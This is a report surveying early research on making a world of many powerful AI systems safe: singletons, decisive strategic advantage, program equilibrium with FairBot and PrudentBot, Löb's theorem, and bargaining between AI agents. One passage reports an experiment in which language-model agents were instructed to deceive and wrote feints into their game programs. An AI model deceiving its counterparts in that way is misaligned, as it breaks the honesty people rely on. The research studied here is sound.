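# Research before 2019 on making a world of many powerful AI systems safe

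## One dominant AI or many: the ideas and terms

AI safety is the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the field's early writing concerned a single system, built by one project, that would become so capable that nothing else on Earth could resist it. The task was to give that system the right goals. Other researchers assumed that many powerful AI systems would exist at once, with different owners and aims, so that even a well-designed system would have to deal with others that might cheat or threaten it. This report covers their work up to the end of 2018. Their vocabulary comes partly from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and partly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford until it closed in 2024.

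### How one AI might come out on top

The single-winner picture usually starts with an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this passage at the start of his analysis of the idea. The term "intelligence explosion" now covers any very rapid progress that occurs when AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

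Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a rough formula for an intelligence explosion. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Bostrom treated the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power", the effort put into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. At some point the system itself might supply most of the effort. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster, and if it rises quickly enough, the explosion dies out. In 2015 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected that recalcitrance would rise this way, with progress hitting a wall of exponentially growing complexity. By August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading AI developers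 were saying that machines had begun accelerating their own evolution.

An intelligence explosion could put one party in charge only if that party gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), one of a series of weekly guides to Bostrom's book, explains how he thought this could happen. In past technological contests, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how fast the projects are progressing. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and both projects follow the same curve. The leader is about 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every year, but 8,192 times as capable (thirteen doublings) if it doubles every week. Leaked ideas would narrow the gap, and a government might seize the leading project.

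Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissent to the same guide, doubted that a lead of this kind was likely. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to itself, and because a small group still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its tools are overwhelmingly better. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but improbable. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, raised a related objection. He held that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the world. Brundage himself concluded that Bostrom had shown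 the scenario to be worth taking seriously but had not settled whether it would happen.

Grace also distinguishes capability from unified control of it. The copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because thousands of different parties could each control some of them.

### Singletons

A project that gained such an advantage could use it to create a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defined the word as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can stop any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

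Bostrom meant "singleton" to be a "much broader and more abstract" concept than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to stop. A singleton could also have no ruler at all. If every advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, those cultures together would count as one. So might the followers of a moral code that tells them to favour one another, because once enough people follow it and can check who else does, everybody else has a selfish reason to join. However, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and institutions with their own purposes, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might do little more than guarantee security,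 so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it.

According to Bostrom, these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, which many independent powers could solve by acting together but may be unable to solve while each looks after itself. This ability was also his reason for wanting a singleton, provided it was a good one. He had four such problems in mind. The first was arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. The second was a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources there, which Hanson had predicted from a model in 1998. The third was extreme inequality, where one state or clique gains a technological lead and uses it against everyone else. The fourth was evolutionary competition that gradually shapes the population into something dreadful, which a singleton could prevent by changing what it takes to thrive.

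Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas if one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants, invade it or serve as a model for its reformers. He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force while rivals still have real power could be a disaster. He nonetheless thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and that one with good enough surveillance might last forever. His historical evidence was the growth of political organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This is suggestive at best, since the trend has not yet produced a singleton, and Bostrom himself called the question open.

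### Multipolar outcomes

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems, or several powers equipped with AI, coexist and none can overrule the rest. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and a co-author use the terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, while Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts one AI that controls everything with a more or less stable balance among many. The distinction depends on how control is divided, not on the number of AI systems. A million systems under one authority make a singleton, while two rival powers with one system each make a multipolar world.

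Bostrom took up this possibility in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Grace's guide to the first part of that chapter, *Superintelligence 17* (2015), records his point that a multipolar world is harder to analyse, because one has to know how the agents will interact as well as what each wants. She also warns that the little space the book gives the subject probably did not reflect wide agreement that a singleton was more likely or more important. Hanson in particular had argued loudly for the opposite.

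The dangers in chapter 11 are mostly economic and evolutionary. Bostrom assumed that cheap machine substitutes for human labour would be introduced quickly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages would then fall to about the cost of running the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to live, and the owners of capital would receive all the income. If newly created minds could draw on a common pool of resources, their population would grow until resources ran short. This would happen fast, because a program can copy itself far more quickly than people can have children. *Superintelligence 18*, by Grace, covers the later part of the chapter, which concerns the digital minds themselves. They might live much like slaves, and selection might favour those that liked it. An employer might copy a mind for a task and switch it off afterwards. In the long run the most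 competitive minds might not be conscious at all, which would leave an advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. A multipolar world could also turn into a singleton later.

In this scenario, competition causes the harm even if no AI is hostile, but each step depends on assumptions that people could contest or change. Grace thought mass poverty among biological humans was not especially likely, because people with some capital would do well if they kept most of it and did not multiply too fast. The chapter also describes a way to avoid the population trap by making parents pay for their offspring from their own resources. But someone would have to enforce that rule, and a multipolar world has no authority over the parties that could do so.

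### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of how parties can knowingly harm themselves in this way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it around 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. In the one-shot version, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs used in the entry on the game in Arbital, an online reference work. The first player's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

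| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one example, two states are each deciding whether to build a new weapon, and cooperating means holding back. If the other state holds back, building yields 3 and holding back yields 2. If the other state builds, building yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Building is therefore better whatever the other state does. The other state has the same payoffs, so both build and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had held back.

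A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player would gain by changing their own move while the others keep to theirs. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only one in this game, since in every other outcome at least one cooperator could gain by defecting. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but mutual defection is not, because both players would be better off if both cooperated.

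A Pareto-optimal outcome can be unfair. The two lopsided cells, with payoffs of 3 and 0, are Pareto-optimal, just as mutual cooperation is, because any other outcome would give the agent who gets 3 a lower payoff. Agents can therefore agree to avoid waste and still fight over which efficient outcome to choose.

The table also shows the supposed benefit of a singleton. If an authority above both players fines each defector 2 units, a player facing a cooperator gets 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets −1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is then the better move in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 1 unit. In a multipolar world nobody can impose the fine, so the players need another way to move from mutual defection (bottom right) to mutual cooperation (top left), such as an agreement they can check, a reputation worth protecting,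 or a way for each to see how the other will decide.

### What counts as work on the problem

In this report, the "neglect charge" is the claim that AI safety researchers gave too little attention to multipolar outcomes because they pictured one all-powerful AI. A later essay, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, still presents these outcomes as underexplored.

Testing the charge means counting, and counting needs a rule. A piece of research counts here as mitigation work if it meets three conditions:

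1. It accepts a world with several powerful AI systems or several powers equipped with AI.
2. It proposes or studies a way to make that world go well.
3. It was public by the end of 2018.

Research on preventing a multipolar world does not meet the first condition, and a forecast of how badly such a world might go meets the second only if its author also looks for a remedy.

Three kinds of work are borderline cases. The first is the general game theory of software agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that read each other's code and cooperate in the one-shot game, but it extends results that originated elsewhere. Ken Binmore had considered players who exchange their programs in the 1980s and concluded that cooperation in the dilemma was still irrational, while Moshe Tennenholtz reached a cooperative result through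 research on multi-agent systems. Results like these may be exactly what is needed for powerful AI systems, whatever purpose the researchers had in mind.

Models of races between AI developers are also hard to classify. They include several competitors, as the first condition requires, but the race may end with one winner in control of everything, making the multipolar period only a stage on the way to a singleton. Treaties are even harder to classify. States that sign one remain separate powers, but an agreement effective enough to bind them all might itself be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. The apparent size of the body of mitigation work depends a good deal on whether one includes these three kinds.

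## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's programs

Computer programs can take each other's source code as input and examine it before acting, whereas people deciding whether to cooperate have to guess what the other side will do. This changes the prisoner's dilemma even when the players meet only once and no authority can punish defectors. In the ordinary game, a player's move has no effect on the opponent's. But if the opponent can read the player's code, a player who chooses a cooperative program may get the opponent to cooperate.

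Game theorists model this as a program game. Each player submits a program, the two programs read each other, and each outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are those in the prisoner's dilemma table above. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which the players' moves are the programs they submit.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He had the internet economy in mind, where simple programs already placed bids for eBay's users. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to the public. Each can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

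If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz extended this approach to every game with finitely many moves. The shared program can specify what each player does and how to punish anyone who submits a different program. This lets players sustain any feasible outcome in which each gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to hold their payoff down. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. They had long known similar ones for repeated games, where the threat of later punishment deters players from deviating.

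The program's weakness is that it compares texts and ignores behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) noted that it would defect against an opponent identical except for one added comment, and that a version in C++ would defect against one in Python. Players who can talk beforehand could agree on a text, but developers who build complicated systems separately are unlikely to write the same one. Looser textual checks are easy to fool. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

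### FairBot and Löb's theorem

At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, researchers worked on programs that would respond to what an opponent does, whatever its code looks like. The resulting paper, by Barasz and colleagues, presents a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms are enough to reason about what a program will output because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since any opponent it cooperates with also cooperates.

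Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is much harder to see, since each FairBot seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. The usual guess is that the search goes in circles, finds nothing and ends in defection.

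Write □p for "Peano arithmetic contains a proof of p". Löb's theorem then reads:

**If Peano arithmetic proves □p → p, then Peano arithmetic proves p.**

In words, if the system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", then it can prove p. This is odd because the quoted statement sounds harmless for any p. Suppose p is 1 = 0. If the system could prove "if 1 = 0 has a proof, then 1 = 0", then by Löb's theorem it could prove 1 = 0. A consistent system therefore cannot prove even this modest statement of its own reliability. This result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

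The theorem helps FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. For the same reason, □A → B. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts from the programs' code.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, those two proofs make B and A true. So □(A and B) → (A and B), and Peano arithmetic can prove this too.
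3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

This argument depends only on each program cooperating when a suitable proof exists, so the two programs don't need to have the same text.

The agents do not get stuck waiting for each other because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain it roughly as follows. Take the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, both agents cooperate." From a proof of this sentence, one could construct a proof that both agents cooperate, and that second proof would make them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both agents cooperate. That is what the sentence asserts, so this reasoning has proved it, and both agents do cooperate. Critch and his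 coauthors compare the result to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a real defect, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without being owed cooperation in return. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into a form that would put its host in hospital, though people feel no obligation to infect their friends in return.

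Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot passes the second check only if PrudentBot may use an extra axiom there, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to assume consistency to rule out such a proof. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

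The table shows the moves the four programs make against one another. C means cooperate and D means defect, and the row program's move comes first.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| **PrudentBot** | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |

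PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. A program that uses only proofs about how its opponent acts towards it may be unable to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both may provably cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues showed that no such program can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot.

PrudentBot is still not the best possible program, and there may not be one. The paper describes a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. More generally, if two programs in this proof-based family behave differently towards some member of the family, some third member cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues doubted that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could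 not turn that doubt into a definition of the best program.

### Proofs of limited length

The 2014 programs search through proofs of every length, which no physical computer can do. Critch, then at MIRI, studied a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters. Löb's original theorem does not settle how this program behaves, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k characters.

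Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length. Here □ₙp means "p has a proof of at most n characters", and p(k) is a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If the proof system can prove that □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for all k, then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. This works because writing down k takes only about log k characters. As the limit rises, the proof that the programs cooperate grows much more slowly than the limit, so it eventually fits.

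The result also covers agents other than copies of FairBot. Critch calls an agent "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The permitted length increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such agents cooperate once both their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. PrudentBot was harder to adapt, and in 2022 Critch and colleagues still listed whether a bounded version exists as an open problem.

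Searching for a proof is also slow, because checking every string of characters takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues replied that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If the designers put the known proof of cooperation first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. But a ready-made proof fits only programs that resemble the ones it was written for, which brings back some of the need to agree on a standard in advance.

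### Simulation instead of proof

A program could also find out what its opponent does by simulating it. But two programs that each simulate the other and copy its move would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018) solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent acts against it and does the same.

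When the program plays against a copy of itself, the first copy usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation has a probability ε of being the last, so the chain is certain to end eventually. The last program simulated cooperates unconditionally, and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1 percent, there are 99 nested simulations on average. Filan thought this wasteful, and Oesterheld answered that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of the work.

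The payoffs show why an opponent should cooperate. Suppose it cooperates with Oesterheld's program with probability q. On the payoffs used here, its average payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

As long as ε is below one half, this increases with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε, or 1.02 when ε is 1 percent, and the small gain over 1 results from how the program avoids the endless loop.

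Oesterheld likened his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. He showed how to convert other repeated-game strategies into programs for single-round games, and proved that the programs inherit the strategies' properties. His program also achieves mutual cooperation with some proof-based programs. Suppose its opponent cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is easy to prove because Oesterheld's program either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent's move, so both cooperate.

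Like FairBot, this program cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that this would be hard to fix and was not obviously a mistake. A rival who knows the theory might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting programs that check how their opponents treat CooperateBot.

The 2018 method works for two players and reaches only some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extended it to three or more players. They proved that simulation-based programs can reach all of those outcomes if they share a source of random numbers, but not without one. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* adapts Oesterheld's approach to players with private information.

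### Neural networks and visible code

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. A rival could have all the weights and still be unable to prove anything useful about what the system will do. Oesterheld asked which real programs one can prove things about. He and Filan regard the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent, and Filan was unsure whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for such beliefs.

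Critch and colleagues were more hopeful. They listed what an agent needs for their theorems to apply: a language that can express numbers and computations, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They expected very general reasoners to have these abilities. But MIRI's own experience suggests that the results do not automatically extend to agents that reason differently. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, the institute's theorists later moved from agents that prove things to agents that make probabilistic predictions, and lost Löbian cooperation. Their substitute for FairBot cooperated slightly more often than it expected its opponent to, but it was not the best reply to a copy of itself.

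Simulation looks better suited to neural networks, since a network that nobody can analyse can still be run on a test case. But the owner would have to let a rival run a faithful copy, and the rival would have to trust that the system it tested was the one that would act.

A language model could also write a short, readable program that plays on its behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models could understand such programs. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when comments and class names were removed, and 84 percent when every name was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

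They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. The agents could repeatedly read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote feints into their code but did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population, the agents settled into approximate program equilibria. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for cooperation in a single encounter, because each program played ten rounds and could use ordinary reciprocity. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which agents trained by trial and error did not reach cooperative equilibria even though they could see each other's workings.

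Instead of exact proofs, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, to check results about length-limited proofs. They also settled one of the match-ups that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open, and modelled programs with only partial information about each other, such as knowing that an opponent belongs to the same model family. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable and led to more of it in simulated evolution. So cooperation does not depend entirely on perfect access to source code, at least in simple games.

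### What the researchers were working towards

Only some of this research began from a concern about a world of many powerful AI systems. Tennenholtz wrote about economics and software agents on the internet. Barasz and colleagues cared mostly about decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should do. They presented their theorems as showing that a better decision theory is possible, though not yet practical. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents would now cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and the computations may be intractable.

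Critch argued that automated systems might come to reason about one another's design, and that researchers should study the resulting dynamics before anyone deploys such systems. His model was Thomas Schelling, who began his work on nuclear deterrence with very simple games. A grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, supported the research. Critch also used FairBot to argue against causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. If two FairBots print their answers at the same moment in separate rooms, neither printout can affect the other, so causal reasoning seems to favour printing "defect". Critch replied that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so the outcome that makes defection tempting cannot occur.

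The 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues opens with automation and AI governance, and also applies the theory to human institutions that can read one another's bylaws. Oesterheld similarly told Filan in 2026 that program games are worth studying because people may delegate more and more decisions to AI systems. Critch's 2016 paper counts as mitigation work under the three conditions set out earlier. The 2014 paper had other stated aims, so the case for including it rests on how useful its results are.

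### Choosing among equilibria

Visible code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by submitting a different program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium in which players do not randomise remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly.

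Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Two CUPODs with a high enough limit on proof length defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems kinder than FairBot because it cooperates by default. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to become more transparent to adopt FairBot's policy first.

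Even players who all want to cooperate may disagree about the terms. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. On the payoffs used here, the first player gets 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program defects against any other arrangement, which would leave the first with at most 1. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that in games with several attractive outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining but do not solve it. They expected more trouble when three agents must agree by majority how to divide a prize or else lose it. Two agents can also fail to agree, since if each developer submits a program that defects unless its own side gets 2.4, both programs defect and each developer gets 1.

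## Bargaining and shared control between agents with different goals

Between 2013 and 2018, three AI risk researchers looked for ways to keep disagreements over terms from ending in deadlock. Brian Tomasik argued that rivals should divide what they would otherwise fight over. Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a way to reject unfair terms without losing every deal. Andrew Critch worked out how one machine could serve two owners with different beliefs and different goals.

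### Splitting instead of gambling

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagined deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first AI with general human-level abilities. The deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. The winner takes control of everything. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each.

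They could instead agree that the welfarists will remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. The welfarists would keep some of every species. Tomasik supposed that each side would value this arrangement at about 60, and would get it for certain.

Both sides can get more than half because each gives up what matters least to it. For illustration, Tomasik assumed that if the welfarists get x, the ecologists can get up to 100 − x²/100. Raising the welfarists from 0 to 20 then lowers the ecologists' maximum by only 4, while raising them from 80 to 100 lowers it by 36. On this curve, both can get about 62 at once. In Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), Paul gives up meat, which he regards as a small sacrifice, and in return Victoria, who cares more about animals, gives several hundred dollars a year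 to fight poverty, Paul's priority.

Some rivals have nothing to gain from a deal. If one AI wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and each values every extra unit of material as much as the last, then a guaranteed half of the material is worth as much to each as an even chance of getting all of it. An agent with increasing returns would prefer the gamble. Tomasik's example is an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give it a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all of it would give half the maximum on average. He thought such agents were rare.

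The terms also depend on each side's odds of winning. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance, they will refuse anything below 80, and the welfarists will refuse anything below 20. Many deals satisfy both. Tomasik chose among them with a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Under this rule, the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Tomasik acknowledged that "might makes right" in such bargains and saw no way around it.

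### Why rivals fight anyway

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why states go to war when they could split what they are fighting over. He argued that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to a costly fight, and that two main obstacles can keep rational leaders from reaching it.

One obstacle is private information. Suppose each side in Tomasik's race believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each demands at least 70, but they can get only 62 each on the curve, so they race. Talking may not help, because each side gains by appearing stronger than it is. Powell (2006) describes the resulting choice as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the state that makes it. So a rational state may make an offer that its rival might reject.

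The other obstacle is commitment. A state that expects to be much stronger next year will struggle to convince others that it will still honour this year's terms. Tomasik thought commitment would be especially hard in AI development, which he compared to the "wild west", because a faction that had already won would face no opposition. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to states racing towards superintelligence and concludes that both obstacles, especially commitment, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

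*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) adapts from Powell a way to avoid fighting over a prize that cannot be divided. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each, and one has an 80 percent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 70 on average to the stronger country and 10 to the weaker one. If both trust a simulator of the war, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner, which is worth 80 and 20 on average. The loser still has to hand the territory over, so the commitment problem remains.

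Clifton wrote his agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which also hosts Tomasik's essay. Clifton expected AI to change how well parties can model one another and make credible commitments. That could remove both of Fearon's obstacles, but an agent that can commit to a peace deal can also commit to carrying out a threat.

### Refusing unfair offers without ending all deals

Even if both sides can keep their promises, they may disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which grew out of a MIRI workshop. In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the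 first agent 14 and the other 9.

An agent that accepts these terms because 9 is more than 8 will keep getting them from anyone who can read its code. But if an agent refuses everything below its own idea of fairness and meets an honest agent with a slightly different idea, both get 8.

Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. If you think 12 each is fair, and your opponent thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, you refuse its terms because accepting would reward it for its view. You can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for your opponent, because it would have got 12 by agreeing with you. Both of you still get more than 8, and nobody gains by pretending to have a self-serving idea of fairness.

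A later version uses chance to remove the gain from making unfair offers. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016, considers a game in which a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks 5 each is fair, but the proposer wants to keep 6 and offers 4. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer gets 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, the same as from a fair offer. If the probability is just under 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less on average from the unfair offer than from the fair one. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains the rule with the same numbers and adds that a lopsided offer could be an honest mistake, which is a reason not to punish it more heavily.

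Yudkowsky's suggested formula for accepting an offer q below 5 is

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The exponent, slightly above 1, makes the proposer's average fall a little with each step away from fairness.

| Proposer keeps | Offer to responder | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
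| 7 | 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| 8 | 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 |
| 9 | 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 |

When the proposer offers 4, both players get nothing about one time in six, which wastes 1.68 units on average. The responder bears nearly all of this loss, getting 3.33 on average instead of the 5 it considers fair or the 4 it would get by always accepting. The rule therefore makes sense only if the proposer knows about it in advance and may change the offer because of it. The responder must also be willing to reject an offer of 4 when the rule requires it, even though accepting would then be better than getting nothing.

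Some waste may be unavoidable, because according to the same entry, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had proved that no bargaining solution can both guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome and give agents no reason to lie about what they want. In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful compromise, in which each player gets what the other considers its fair share. In the example above, you would get 11 and your opponent 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another commenter objected that your opponent would get 12 however little it thought you deserved, so it would lose nothing by shortchanging you, and a slightly spiteful agent would do so.

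People also reject unfair offers, but they reject very unfair ones much more often than Yudkowsky's formula would. In one set of experiments he cites, where two people split $10, responders accepted offers of $5 in 96 percent of cases, $4 in 79 percent and $3 in only 45 percent. Proposers therefore earned an average of $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3. Responders who did well on a test of careful reasoning were more lenient towards mildly unfair offers, so proposers who offered them $4 earned $5.52 on average, more than from an even split.

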